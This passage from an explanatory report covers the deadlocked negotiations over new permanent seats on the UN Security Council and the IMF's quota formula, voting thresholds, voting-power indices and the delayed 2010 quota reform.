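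Elected seats avoid most of this problem because a member loses its seat unless it wins another vote. A country could in theory win re-election for fifty years under the Uniting for Consensus plan, but it would have to keep persuading other states that it deserved to stay.

This uncertainty is the G4's main objection. The chairs of the 2026 talks had suggested "fixed regional seats" as a compromise between the two kinds of plan. Yamazaki (2026), in *Joint G4 Statement by Brazil, Germany, India, and Japan*, replied that such seats would differ little from today's elected ones, because no member could count on staying. African states likewise reject longer-term seats as a substitute for permanent ones. A government that can expect to serve indefinitely can build expertise and relationships that a temporary member may lack, and it does not have to campaign. Uniting for Consensus sees the need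 to campaign as an advantage, because it gives members a reason to listen to the states that elect them.

The other common objection to adding only elected seats is that it leaves the position of the original five unchanged. India told the June 2026 talks that such a reform would be "bordering on failure", according to News On AIR's *India cautions UNSC reforms fail if expansion limited to only non-permanent category* (2026). In October, Harish went further and said that the 1965 enlargement, which added only elected members, had strengthened the five. This seems wrong for ordinary votes, because their share of the seats fell. It is more persuasive for the veto, which the same five countries now hold over more members.

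Pakistan draws the opposite conclusion. Arab News' *Pakistan proposes layered reforms to curb UN Security Council veto power* reports its argument that a larger elected majority makes a veto more politically damaging to the country that casts it. On votes where nobody uses a veto, the Uniting for Consensus draft would certainly strengthen elected members. A resolution would need 15 votes, so the 20 elected members could pass one with five to spare. Under the G4's 25-seat draft, a resolution would need 14 votes and there would be 14 elected members, so a single dissenter would force the others to find support among the permanent members. It is much less certain that a larger majority would deter a veto, since eleven votes in favour did not deter Russia over Western Sahara.

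India's objection applies to all three plans, because none removes a permanent seat or takes a veto from its present holder. The Uniting for Consensus draft would have listed the five permanent members again in Article 23, with the names of China and Russia updated. The group said in 2024 that permanent membership should ideally end, but its draft kept it. A proposal from outside the three groups, in PassBlue's *Security Council Reform* (2025), would convert the five permanent seats into renewable ten-year seats without a veto. That would change the founding members' shares directly, but all five permanent members would have to ratify it.

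## Why has no plan for new permanent seats been adopted?

No plan for new permanent seats has reached a vote in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Supporters came closest in 1997 and 2005. Since 2009 they have argued for new seats in talks that have not yet produced a draft resolution.

### The attempts of 1997 and 2005

In December 1993 the Assembly set up a working group, open to all UN members, on enlarging the Council. The group worked by consensus and agreed on very little. In March 1997 its chair, Razali Ismail of Malaysia, put forward his own plan to add five permanent members without a veto and four elected members. Two of the permanent seats would go to industrialised countries, which most delegates took to mean Germany and Japan. Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean would get one each.

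Razali wanted the Assembly to vote first on the number and type of new seats, then on the countries to fill them, and finally on amending the Charter. The last vote would need two thirds of all UN members, as Article 108 requires, but the first would need only two thirds of the states voting. Italy, Pakistan, Mexico, Egypt and several others, who called themselves the Coffee Club, objected to the new permanent seats and to the lower majority for the first vote.

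The plan's opponents won the dispute over the required majority. In November 1998 the Assembly decided that any resolution on the Council's membership would need the votes of two thirds of all members, then 124 of 185. Razali's rule required only two thirds of those voting, so 107 votes would have been enough if 25 states had abstained or stayed away. The decision prevented supporters from building momentum with a smaller majority first, though it did not make the final step harder, because amending the Charter already required 124 votes. Razali's plan never came to a vote.

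The next attempt came in the summer of 2005, when the G4, the African states and Uniting for Consensus each submitted a draft. The UN had 191 members, so a draft needed 128 votes, and the G4 could not expect to reach that number without Africa's 53 states. Ministers from the G4 and the African Union met in London in late July and worked out how to merge their drafts. African states would drop their demand for an immediate veto, and the G4 would add another elected seat to its plan. Nigeria, which chaired the AU, favoured a compromise, but at a summit in Addis Ababa on 4 August, African leaders refused to drop the demand.

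That left the G4 without enough votes. Twelve states had sponsored the Uniting for Consensus draft, and if they and all 53 African states had withheld their votes, the G4 could have won at most 126. The G4 did not ask for a vote. Two permanent members had also been working against the plan. The United States, which wanted a seat for Japan but not the whole G4 plan, had urged members to vote no. China opposed a seat for Japan, and its ambassador said that he and his American counterpart had agreed to work together to stop the G4.

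### How a minority can stop a plan

The present talks, known as the intergovernmental negotiations, began in February 2009. They take place in informal meetings of the whole Assembly, which can discuss proposals but cannot adopt them. The ambassadors of Kuwait and the Netherlands currently co-chair the talks. Delegates discuss five topics: the categories of member, the veto, regional representation, the Council's size and working methods, and its relationship with the Assembly.

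The talks on Security Council reform have no draft text to negotiate over. In most UN negotiations, a chair circulates a draft early on, and delegates propose changes line by line, put the disputed words in brackets and bargain over them. In the Council talks, the chairs issue an "elements paper", which lists the points on which states agree and disagree, and groups of states present their own plans, called models. Before a vote could take place, the chairs would have to merge the models into one, delegates would have to accept it as a basis for negotiation, and somebody would have to submit the result to the formal Assembly.

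The two-thirds rule applies only at the end of this process. Until then, the chairs proceed only if nobody strongly objects, so a small group can hold up a plan that most states favor. According to IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026), Uniting for Consensus blocks any negotiating text until there is consensus, although delegates can hardly reach consensus without a text. IANS is an Indian agency and its account is partisan, but members of the group defend much the same practice. South Korea's delegate said in May 2026 that majority voting could not settle the differences over permanent seats and the veto, and that a premature vote would split the UN.

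The Assembly's 2008 decision calls for a solution with "the widest possible political acceptance by Member States", according to the United Nations page on the talks. The decision does not mention consensus, so India argues that the consensus practice is a disguised veto with no legal basis, IANS reports. South Korea cites the same phrase as a reason to keep looking for broad agreement. Both readings are possible because the phrase does not specify how many states must agree.

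When a session ends without agreement, the Assembly carries the talks over to the next. It did so most recently on 28 July 2026, by a voice vote. China's envoy welcomed the decision and called the talks the only legitimate platform for discussing reform, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026). A state content with the present Council loses nothing by continuing the talks.

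India's complaint overlooks the G4's option to submit a draft and ask for a vote, as it nearly did in 2005. The option remains open because Council reform stays on the Assembly's formal agenda. A dozen opponents could not defeat the draft, because blocking a two-thirds majority takes 65 of the 193 members. Pakistan's delegate raised this point in February 2026, asking "what are we doing here?" if most states wanted new permanent seats, as the G4 had again said.

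No plan seems to have had enough support. In 2015 the chair of the talks collected written positions from 122 states, and by India's count 113 of them supported more permanent seats. That was 16 short of the 129 votes an amendment needs. Those 113 states also agreed only on the principle. Some wanted the new permanent members to have vetoes at once and others wanted no new vetoes, so a draft that settled the question would have lost some of their support.

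The best argument for the G4's demand for a negotiating text is that it might help to close the gap, because states would have to say which compromises they could accept. But some supporters of new permanent seats oppose the demand too. Egypt, which backs the African plan, told the February meeting that rushing into text-based talks would harden positions. Algeria said such talks should wait until members had met Africa's demands and reached consensus on all five topics, according to the United Nations transcript.

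### From the Pact for the Future to December 2026

The Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, seemed to offer a way to end the deadlock. The leaders promised to treat Africa as a special case and to make correcting its historical exclusion a priority. A chair's paper from the United Nations (2025) calls this the most progressive and concrete commitment to Council reform since the 1960s. The leaders also asked for a consolidated model for Council reform.

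However, the Pact's wording came out of the same consensus process. A letter from the United Nations (2024) shows that the chairs of the Council talks sent their text to the Pact's negotiators on the understanding that nobody would reopen it. On the main dispute, the categories of membership, the leaders agreed only to intensify their efforts to reach agreement. A year later the Assembly described the consolidated model as something to develop "in the future", based on points of convergence as well as on states' own models. Since states do not agree on permanent seats, opponents can argue that a consolidated model should leave those seats out.

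In 2026 the chairs tried their own compromise, the fixed regional seats mentioned earlier. AlBanai (2026), Kuwait's ambassador and co-chair, describes it in *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation (IGN)*. The Council would gain six or seven seats, each tied to a region, and would have no more than about 22 members. The Assembly would elect countries to these seats for long terms and could re-elect each up to twice. While they served, they would have the same powers as the five permanent members, including the veto.

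Each side objected to a different part of this proposal. The G4, the African states and L.69 refused to accept renewable terms in place of permanent seats. Pakistan called the idea interesting but opposed any new veto. India objected that members could not give a veto to a region without knowing which country would use it. Brazil objected to the procedure, saying the chairs should merge the plans that states had submitted before adding their own. China and Russia were among the most welcoming, but this committed them to little because the main supporters of reform had already rejected the idea.

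Delegates also disagreed about how the elements paper should describe support for new permanent seats. In May the G4 complained that the paper called this support "significant" instead of saying that it came from a majority. The chairs issued a revised paper on 10 June, but five days later India's ambassador said that it still failed to reflect the majority's views, according to South Asian Herald (2026). Japan repeated the complaint for the G4 in July, when the session ended.

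There were more speeches in the autumn but no draft. The Assembly's new president, Khalilur Rahman, intends to lead the process, according to IANS's *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process* (2026), but a spokesperson would not say whether this meant any new steps to speed it up. On 22 October, China told the Assembly that it opposed setting deadlines. Севрюк and Костина (2026) reported in *Масса вето*, published in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, that the subject would come up again at meetings in December and that first agreements were expected by the end of the year. The latest news as of 5 December was another appeal, this time from the secretary-general, António Guterres. He said that having three European countries as permanent members of the Council no longer matched the world, according to Таран (2026) in *«Принципиальное расхождение подходов»*. His remark helps Africa's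 case more than Germany's, since a German seat would raise the number of European permanent members to four.

### Where the five permanent members stand

France is the most supportive of the five permanent members. In February 2026 its delegate backed permanent seats for the G4 (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan) and two for African states, on a Council of about 25 members. He or she also asked for talks on a single text to begin without delay. In May, France added that the African seats should come with the veto, according to a United Nations transcript. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the General Assembly in September 2024 that the G4 countries should have permanent seats and that Africa should have permanent representation.

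The American position has changed with the government. President Biden said in 2022 that Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean should have permanent seats, and endorsed Germany, India and Japan, according to Good Morning America. In September 2024 the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, offered African countries two permanent seats without a veto. Africa Confidential's *Will Africa get its permanent seats on the UN Security Council?* judged that the lack of a veto would probably be a deal-breaker unless the five permanent members gave up or limited their own. The offer fell well short of the African position and was less generous than the G4's 2005 draft, which left new vetoes open for review.

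The offer also came from an administration that has since left office, according to ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026). Under President Trump, American diplomats have talked mostly about other kinds of reform. In an October 2025 debate, the US representative focused on operational reform, accountability and the choice of the next secretary-general, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for urgent reform of the Security Council* (2025). A year later, the United States told the Assembly about its cuts to the UN budget.

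China says reform should give developing countries more seats and put Africa first, but it opposes nearly every step that would bring a vote closer. Xinhua's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026) reports that Ambassador Fu Cong rejected a hastily adopted consolidated model, text-based negotiations and timelines until members reach a clear consensus. Fu also opposed moving the discussion to any other forum. China prefers rotating regional seats to new permanent ones. In February, its delegate said Japan was disqualified from a permanent seat because it had failed to reflect on its wartime aggression.

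Russia also supports more seats for Africa, Asia and Latin America, but not for regions that are already well represented, which counts against Germany. Its delegate told the February meeting that a reform should have the backing of "many more than two-thirds" of members and, ideally, all of them. The delegate warned that forcing one through with about 130 votes could threaten the UN's existence. The Charter requires two-thirds of members, or 129 votes, so Russia is in effect asking for a higher amendment threshold. It also insists that reform must not weaken the permanent members' prerogatives, according to allAfrica's *Reform, or Lose Trust* (2026). At the end of October, its deputy envoy, Anna Evstigneeva, said that no plan yet had the support of an overwhelming majority, according to Russian state agency РИА Новости's *Согласованной модели реформы Совбеза ООН пока нет, заявили в ООН*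 (2026).

### Rivals of the candidates

One explanation for the deadlock is that countries do not want a neighbour to gain a status they lack. The membership of Uniting for Consensus fits this explanation well. If Germany got a permanent seat, Italy would be the only one of Europe's four largest economies without one. Pakistan is India's main rival, South Korea has a long history of conflict with Japan, and Argentina and Mexico compete with Brazil for influence in Latin America.

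Pakistan's statements offer some further support for the rivalry explanation. Pakistan calls the African demand "fundamentally different" from the others because the seats would belong to a region, and it reserves its strongest criticism for countries seeking seats of their own. One would expect this from a state worried mainly about India, but a state with no rival could reasonably make the same distinction. Rivalry also does not obviously explain why Costa Rica, Malta and San Marino belong to the group.

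Even a temporary seat on the Security Council can be worth a good deal of money. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid developing countries received during their two-year terms as elected members with the aid the same countries received in other years between 1946 and 2001. US aid rose by 59 percent during membership, and aid from UN agencies rose by 8 percent.

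For a typical developing country, the extra aid came to about $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN. In years when the Council dealt with major events, which Kuziemko and Werker identified from coverage in the *New York Times*, the figures were about $45 million and $8 million. The timing makes it more likely that the seat was the cause. Aid rose around the time a country was elected to the Council and fell back once it left, a pattern that poverty or a long-standing alliance would be unlikely to produce.

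Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) found a similar pattern at the IMF in *Global horse trading*. Temporary Council members were more likely to take part in IMF lending programmes, and some evidence suggested that their loans came with fewer conditions. The study covered about 190 countries from 1951 to 2004 and controlled for economic conditions, politics, region and fixed differences between countries. In a companion study of 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, they found that Council members received more World Bank projects, but not larger loans.

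If two years on the Council bring benefits like these, a permanent seat could bring them every year, and a rival would have reason to object. But the studies can explain only part of the opposition. Italy, Canada, Spain and South Korea give aid and do not depend on it, so any benefit they see in a seat must be mainly political. The findings are more relevant to poorer members such as Pakistan, which might reasonably prefer more elected seats that it could win itself. Yet many other poor countries have the same financial interest and still support new permanent seats. Neither study measured what a permanent seat is worth or how governments vote on reform.

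Rivalry alone also cannot explain the deadlock, because twelve states are far too few to defeat an amendment without allies or disagreement among their opponents.

### African unity on the veto

That disagreement has come from African states. If all 54 of them and the twelve members of Uniting for Consensus withheld their votes from a plan without new vetoes, at most 127 states could support it, two short of the number required. The shortfall would have been the same in 2005. No other regional group is large enough to block a plan with the help of so few other states.

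African governments have good reasons to stay together. A smaller demand might pass more easily, but they would then have to choose which two countries get the seats, and that could split the bloc. Insisting on the veto lets them avoid that choice. It has probably also improved the offers they receive. The United States went from general support in 2022 to backing two specific seats in 2024, and France now accepts an African veto.

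This explanation is open to doubt because giving new permanent members a veto, as Africa wants, might not produce a majority either. The Nordic countries support new permanent seats but told the February meeting that more members with today's veto powers could leave the Council unable to act. The Benelux countries (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) were similarly cautious, and Liechtenstein opposed a veto for any new seat. A plan with new vetoes would therefore gain African votes but lose some European ones. It would also need the approval of the United States, which offered Africa permanent seats in 2024 on condition that they had no veto.

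African unity is a weaker explanation for what happened before 2005. Razali's plan met resistance from the Coffee Club and from other developing countries that objected to its timetable and the lower majority it required. African states, which wanted more than the single permanent seat the plan offered them, were one of several obstacles.

### Fear that a larger Council would act less well

Governments have argued for decades that a larger Council might take longer to agree. In the 1990s the United States would not accept more than 21 members, and in 2000 it said it would consider a slightly larger number. The present chairs' limit of about 22 comes from the same concern. France prefers 25 but also says that enlargement must not damage the Council's ability to decide.

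The Council's size is one of the easier subjects in the talks. In May 2026, France's delegate said that recent plans and debates pointed to a Council of 21 to 27 members. Uniting for Consensus, the group most opposed to new permanent seats, wants a Council about as large as the one the G4 proposes. In February, San Marino described the group's plan as eleven new elected seats, which would bring the total to 26. If governments objected mainly to a larger Council, this group would probably propose the smallest one.

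The fear of paralysis is more convincing when it concerns vetoes. The Nordic and Benelux countries are not competing for permanent seats, so self-interest does not easily explain their worry about paralysis. This worry helps explain why the African plan has trouble winning votes in Europe, but it explains much less of the opposition to the G4's plan, which would add no vetoes at first.

### The power to refuse ratification

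The obvious explanation seems to be that the permanent members can block ratification, and some evidence supports it. States may see little point in a bitter vote on an amendment that China or Russia would then refuse to ratify. At least one government has designed its plan with ratification in mind. Liechtenstein told the February meeting that its proposal for renewable seats of eight to ten years was a compromise between several groups, including the five permanent members, "who in any case will have a veto over Charter reform".

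The permanent members can also influence the Assembly without using this power. In 2005 the United States and China campaigned against the G4 draft, as any other opponent could have, but they had more aid, trade and diplomats to draw on. China now asks for consensus before there is a text, which helps prevent a vote after which it might have to refuse a popular amendment in public.

The 1963 enlargement passed the General Assembly with only one permanent member in favour, and the other four ratified it later. The G4 could also win the vote first and seek ratification afterwards if it had 129 votes. So far it has not found them, even though France and Britain, which could each block an amendment, support it. No plan for new permanent seats has got far enough for a permanent member to refuse consent, so the deadlock is closer to Scharpf's joint-decision trap than to entrenchment.

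The ratification power more clearly affects what states are willing to propose. Uniting for Consensus and the African states both want the five permanent members to lose privileges, but neither has included that in its plan.

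## How does the IMF divide votes, and who can block a change?

IMF members hold percentage shares of the vote, unlike permanent seats on the Security Council, which a country either has or doesn't. Members have changed these shares many times since 1944 without rewriting the treaty. Any such change needs 85 percent of all votes, and the United States, with 16.49 percent, is the only member that can block a quota change by itself.

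### How to count a member's votes

The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, gives each member two kinds of votes. Basic votes, which members split equally, make up 5.502 percent of all votes. Each member also has one vote for every 100,000 SDR of its quota. The Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985) reproduces the current text of the Articles.

The SDR, or special drawing right, is a reserve asset that the IMF created in 1969 and also uses as its unit of account. Its value depends on a basket of the dollar, euro, renminbi, yen and pound. According to the IMF's *FY2026 Q3 Quarterly Report*, one SDR was worth about $1.38 at the end of January 2026, so each quota-based vote represented about $138,000 of quota.

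The 191 members' quotas total SDR 476,372 million, which gives 4,763,720 quota-based votes. These are 94.498 percent of all votes, so the basic votes, which make up the rest, come to about 277,360, or 1,452 per member after rounding down. The table shows the vote calculation for the largest member and for Tuvalu, the Pacific island state with the smallest quota.

| | United States | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|
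| Quota | SDR 82,994.2 million | SDR 2.5 million |
| Quota-based votes | 829,942 | 25 |
| Basic votes | 1,452 | 1,452 |
| Total votes | 831,394 | 1,477 |
| Share of all quotas | 17.42% | 0.0005% |
| Share of all votes | 16.49% | 0.03% |

The totals match the list of votes in the appendices to the IMF's annual report (2025). The US quota is about 33,000 times Tuvalu's, but the United States has only 563 times as many votes. Basic votes raise the voting share of every member whose quota is below the average of about SDR 2.5 billion, and they lower the US share by almost one percentage point.

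Until the reform that members agreed in 2008, each member had a flat 250 basic votes, according to the old text reprinted by the Parliament of Australia. As quotas grow, a fixed number of basic votes makes up a smaller share of the total. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025) report in *A Challenging Imperative* that basic votes made up 11.3 percent of the total at the founding and about 16 percent in the late 1950s, when new members were joining, but only 2 percent just before the reform. With today's quotas, 250 votes each would come to 1 percent. The new rule fixes the percentage instead of the number, so small members no longer lose voting share whenever total quotas rise.

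On a few questions, such as whether to waive a limit on borrowing, the Articles also automatically adjust each member's votes to reflect lending and borrowing. A member gains one vote for every SDR 400,000 of its currency that the Fund has lent out, net of repayments, and a borrower loses votes at the same rate.

Small members usually share a director on the 25-director Executive Board, which runs the Fund from day to day. Tuvalu shares one with fourteen other countries, including Australia and South Korea, and that director must cast all 190,379 of the group's votes the same way. Changes in quotas, however, go to the Board of Governors, where each country votes for itself.

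### The bargain behind the first quotas

Quotas determine most votes, so the founders' main decision was how large to make each quota. In April 1943, more than a year before the Bretton Woods conference, the US Treasury's chief international economist, Harry Dexter White, asked Treasury economist Raymond Mikesell for a formula based on gold and dollar holdings, national income and foreign trade. Mikesell's recollection of the request appears in *The Governance* (2024).

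White let Mikesell choose the weights, but they had to give the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain about half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less than the Soviet Union.

The quotas in the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944) come close to White's instructions. The United States received $2,750 million, Britain $1,300 million, the Soviet Union $1,200 million and China $550 million. France came next with $450 million, then India with $400 million. The Soviet Union attended the conference but never joined.

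Colodenco and colleagues describe the first formula as reverse engineered to fit a political agreement among the major economies. The quotas were not arbitrary, though, because the United States had by far the largest economy in 1944 and any reasonable formula would have put it first. But the formula could not be used to settle whether China should rank above France, because White had decided China's place before Mikesell began work on it.

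These founding shares have changed a lot, unlike the permanent seats. The US share of quotas has fallen from 31 percent to 17 percent, and Britain's from 15 percent to 4 percent. China's share was 6.3 percent in 1944 and is 6.4 percent now, but it was much lower for most of the time between.

### The 2008 formula

Members have modified the quota formula only three times, according to a note from the G20, a group of large economies. They agreed on the current version in 2008:

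Calculated quota share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is a member's percentage of the world total. After applying the exponent, the IMF rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent. Colodenco and colleagues examined which countries gain from each part.

- GDP, the value of what an economy produces, is a three-year average that combines two measures. Market exchange rates count for 60 percent of it and help rich countries. The other 40 percent uses purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for the lower price of things like haircuts and rent in poorer countries. For 142 of the 190 members studied, the PPP figure is the larger one.
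- Openness is a five-year average of the money a country receives from and pays to the rest of the world for goods, services, income and transfers. It helps advanced economies, especially small trading and financial centres. Critics object that it counts cross-border flows twice.
- Variability measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows swing around their trend over thirteen years. The idea is that a country with unstable earnings may need to borrow more. It matters most for countries in sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia, and little for China.
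- Reserves are a country's official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets, averaged over twelve months. They help emerging economies in Asia and the Middle East, but have a weight of only 5 percent.

The exponent of 0.95, called the compression factor, shrinks the gap between large and small members. If one country's weighted sum is 100 times another's, its calculated share is only about 79 times as large (100^0.95).

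Suppose a country has 10 percent of world GDP at market rates and 15 percent at PPP. It also has 8 percent of world openness, 6 percent of variability and 20 percent of reserves. Its combined GDP figure is 12 percent (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15), and its weighted sum before compression is 10.3 percent (6 + 2.4 + 0.9 + 1). The sum would be 9.3 percent using only GDP at market rates and 11.8 percent using only GDP at PPP. The choice of GDP measure can therefore change the sum by 2.5 percentage points, nearly as much as India's entire voting share.

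The IMF (2026) acknowledges that members disagree about whether the formula still meets the principles they set for it, which include being simple and broadly acceptable. The members have agreed to work on a new formula.

### Calculated and actual shares

The formula only guides negotiations, and actual quotas can differ widely from it. The table uses the comparison by Colodenco and colleagues, which is based on economic data up to 2022. For India and France, they give the difference between the actual and calculated shares, and the calculated share is worked out from that.

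| Member | Calculated quota share | Actual quota share | Difference (percentage points) | Voting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.78% | 17.43% | −2.65 | 16.49% |
| China | 14.61% | 6.40% | +8.21 | 6.08% |
| India | 3.64% | 2.75% | +0.89 | 2.63% |
| France | 2.93% | 4.23% | −1.30 | 4.03% |

China's gap is larger than all the other gaps in the table combined. Its share of world GDP rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026).

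The United States has too many votes by the formula, but the Congressional Research Service counts it as underrepresented by GDP at market rates, because its share of the world economy is larger than its share of votes. The formula produces a lower figure partly because it includes GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP), of which the US share is smaller, and partly because compression reduces the share of any very large member. France has a weaker case for its share, because its calculated share is already higher than the size of its economy alone would suggest, and its actual share is higher still.

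Colodenco and colleagues calculate that following the formula exactly would take a combined quarter of a percentage point from emerging and developing economies other than China, and 0.59 points from the poorest quarter of members. Luxembourg, with fewer than a million people, would gain slightly more than Indonesia. So a government can argue in good faith that China deserves more votes and still oppose using the formula to provide them.

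Gaps of this size persist partly because of how the IMF distributes quota increases. Members can divide an increase in proportion to existing quotas, which leaves every share unchanged. They can also divide it by the formula or agree on special increases for particular countries. Over the decades, about 70 percent of the average increase was distributed in proportion to existing quotas.

Suppose members raised total quotas by half, dividing 70 percent of the increase in proportion to existing quotas and the rest by the formula. Even if no member used a veto, China's quota share would rise only from 6.4 percent to 7.2 percent, a tenth of the way to its share under the formula.

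### What it takes to change a quota or the Articles

The Articles protect existing quotas in three ways, and each gives blocking power to different members.

Any change in quotas needs 85 percent of the total voting power, not just of the votes cast. The 190 members other than the United States have 4,209,658 votes, or 83.51 percent. That is about 75,000 votes too few, so the United States can block a change alone. Any other member with more than 15 percent of the votes could do the same.

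Groups of countries can also exceed 15 percent together. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy have 16.4 percent between them. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have only 14.1 percent, but adding Indonesia brings them to 15.1 percent. The members of these groups must act together to block a change, whereas the United States can block one alone.

A second rule says that a member's quota cannot change without its consent. France, with 4 percent of the votes, cannot stop other members from raising their quotas, but it can refuse a cut in its own. The rule protects the amount of the quota in SDR, not the percentage, so France's share falls whenever other quotas grow faster.

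Reducing France's quota share from 4.23 percent to its calculated share of 2.93 percent without changing its quota would require total quotas to grow by about 44 percent. The other members would have to pay for that increase. A member normally pays a quarter of its own quota increase in SDRs or another member's currency, and the rest in its own currency. Because a member's quota can't be changed without its consent, rebalancing the Fund is much easier when it needs more money than when it doesn't.

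The third case is amending the Articles. After the Board of Governors approves an amendment, three fifths of the 191 members, or 115 countries, must accept it, and they must together hold 85 percent of the votes. The 77 members with the fewest votes could block an amendment together, despite holding less than 4 percent of the total. They could not block a change in quotas, because that requires no minimum number of countries.

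The consent rule is harder to amend than the 85 percent rule. Every member, including Tuvalu, would have to accept an amendment that removed a member's right to refuse a change in its quota or its right to leave the Fund. The United States and a large enough group of other members could lower the 85 percent threshold on their own.

Lesser decisions need smaller majorities. According to an IMF table, choosing the method for valuing the SDR or suspending a member's voting rights requires a 70 percent majority, while selling gold or expelling a member requires 85 percent. Unless the Articles specify otherwise, a simple majority of the votes cast is enough, so the United States can be outvoted.

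### How four fifths became 85 percent

The original threshold was lower. The founding text on govinfo, the US government's online archive of official publications, required four fifths of the voting power to change quotas, as well as the consent of the member concerned. A country needed more than 20 percent of the votes to block a change alone. If every country listed in 1944 had joined, the United States would have had about 28 percent and Britain about 13 percent.

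An amendment in 1969 introduced the 85 percent majority for changes arising from a general review of quotas, and another in 1978 extended it to all quota changes. In 1969 the United States had more than 20 percent of the votes, so it already had a veto under the old rule. The 1969 amendment immediately benefited the six countries of the European Economic Community, which together had more than 15 percent of the votes but less than 20. The United States needed the higher majority to keep its veto only later, when its share fell below 20 percent.

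If the IMF used a four-fifths rule today, the other members could outvote the United States with 3.5 percentage points to spare. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States chose to let its share decline to make room for new members and reduce its financial commitment, while protecting its veto. Like member A in the earlier club example, it gave up votes but could still block a change. The drop in its voting share, nearly half since the IMF's founding, therefore overstates its loss of influence.

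The 85 percent rule also limits how closely votes can follow the formula. Colodenco and colleagues calculate that if votes followed it strictly, the United States would have 13.99 percent and lose its veto, while China would have 13.84 percent, also too little for a veto. They consider this outcome politically impossible for now, so their own proposals keep the US veto. They quote the economist Paulo Nogueira Batista's remark that "veto power is used to protect veto power". Their judgement about what governments would accept could be wrong, but the United States would have to vote for any change that removed its veto.

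### Votes are not the same as power

The Penrose-Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome, which its percentage of the votes does not show. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed the index in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in the 1960s. The calculation covers every possible group of members that might vote yes. If a group wins with a particular member and would lose without it, that member has a "swing". A member's index is its percentage of all members' swings.

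Take three members with 50, 49 and 1 percent of the votes, and a rule that a proposal needs more than half.

- A and B together win, and both are necessary. Each gets a swing.
- A and C together win with 51 percent, and both are necessary. Each gets a swing.
- A, B and C together win, but only A is necessary, because A could still win with either of the others. A gets a swing.

A has three of the five swings, or 60 percent of the power. B and C have one each, or 20 percent. They have equal power, even though B has 49 times as many votes as C, because either can win with A but not without it.

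If the rule changes to 85 percent but the votes stay the same, passing a decision always requires both A and B and never requires C. A and B then each have 50 percent of the power, and C has none.

A larger club is more like the IMF. Member A has 16 percent of the votes, and twelve others have 7 percent each. Under a simple majority, A can win with any five of the others, while a group without A needs eight members. That gives A 2,508 swings and each of the others 660. Under an 85 percent rule, a proposal needs A and at least ten others. A is necessary to all 79 groups that can pass a proposal, so it has 79 swings, while each of the others has 55.

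| | Simple majority | 85 percent |
|---|---|---|
| A's index (16% of votes) | 24.1% | 10.7% |
| Index of each other member (7% of votes) | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| Possible yes-voting groups that win | 50% | 1% |

On ordinary decisions, the largest member has more power than its votes suggest, because it can choose among many possible partners. Under the 85 percent rule it has less, because it needs almost everyone's support and any three other members can stop it. The rule therefore makes it hard for any member to get a decision passed, even the one with a veto.

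The index is much less informative about the veto itself. Suppose A falls to 14 percent and the other twelve share the remaining 86 percent equally. They can now pass a proposal without A, so A has lost its veto. Yet A's index falls only from 10.7 to 10.4 percent, because just one more group can win, the one in which all twelve vote yes and A votes no.

The calculation gives that group the same probability as each of the other 8,191 combinations, as if governments voted at random. In practice, governments negotiate until most of them support a proposal, so a single large member holding out against nearly everyone else is much more common than the index implies. This happened with the 2010 quota reform while it waited for approval from the US Congress.

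## Why did the IMF's 2010 quota reform take until 2016?

On 15 December 2010, the IMF's governors finished voting to double members' quotas and give large emerging economies more votes. The US Congress did not approve the changes until December 2015. The reform took effect on 26 January 2016, five years and six weeks after the vote and a little over three years after the target date of October 2012. People often call this a "six-year delay", loosely counting the calendar years from 2010 to 2016.

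Some of this time was normal, because many governments need their parliaments' approval to accept a change. The governors approved the previous reform in April 2008, and it took effect only in March 2011, according to the IMF's *Press Release No. 11/64*.

### What members agreed in 2010

The IMF (2010) set out the main parts of the package when its Executive Board approved them that November.

- Total quotas would double from SDR 238.4 billion to SDR 476.8 billion. In return, members would reduce their commitments to the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a standing credit line from some members to the Fund.
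- More than six percentage points of quota share would go to "dynamic" emerging and developing economies, mostly countries whose quotas were small for the size of their economies.
- Members would elect all 24 directors on the Executive Board. Until then, the five countries with the largest quotas had each appointed one.
- Advanced European countries would give up two of their seats on the Board.

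Members also promised to review the quota formula by January 2013 and to complete the next general review of quotas by January 2014, about two years early.

The United States had pushed for much of this. The Articles provide for a Board of 20, and the four extra seats depended on a vote that the United States could block. Inter Press Service's *IMF Criticised for 'Fancy Footwork' over Real Reforms* (2010) reports that it used this power in August 2010 to press European countries to accept reform. Without an agreement, the extra seats would have disappeared, so the default outcome worked against the countries with the most seats.

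The table gives quota shares for the main gainers and losers, and for the United States. The figures come from the IMF's *Illustration of Proposed Quota and Voting Shares* (2010), and the "before" column includes the increases agreed in 2008.

| Member | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.00% | 6.39% | +2.40 |
| Brazil | 1.78% | 2.32% | +0.53 |
| South Korea | 1.41% | 1.80% | +0.39 |
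| Turkey | 0.61% | 0.98% | +0.37 |
| Mexico | 1.52% | 1.87% | +0.35 |
| India | 2.44% | 2.75% | +0.31 |
| United States | 17.67% | 17.41% | −0.26 |
| France and the UK (each) | 4.51% | 4.23% | −0.28 |
| Netherlands | 2.17% | 1.83% | −0.33 |
| Canada | 2.67% | 2.31% | −0.36 |
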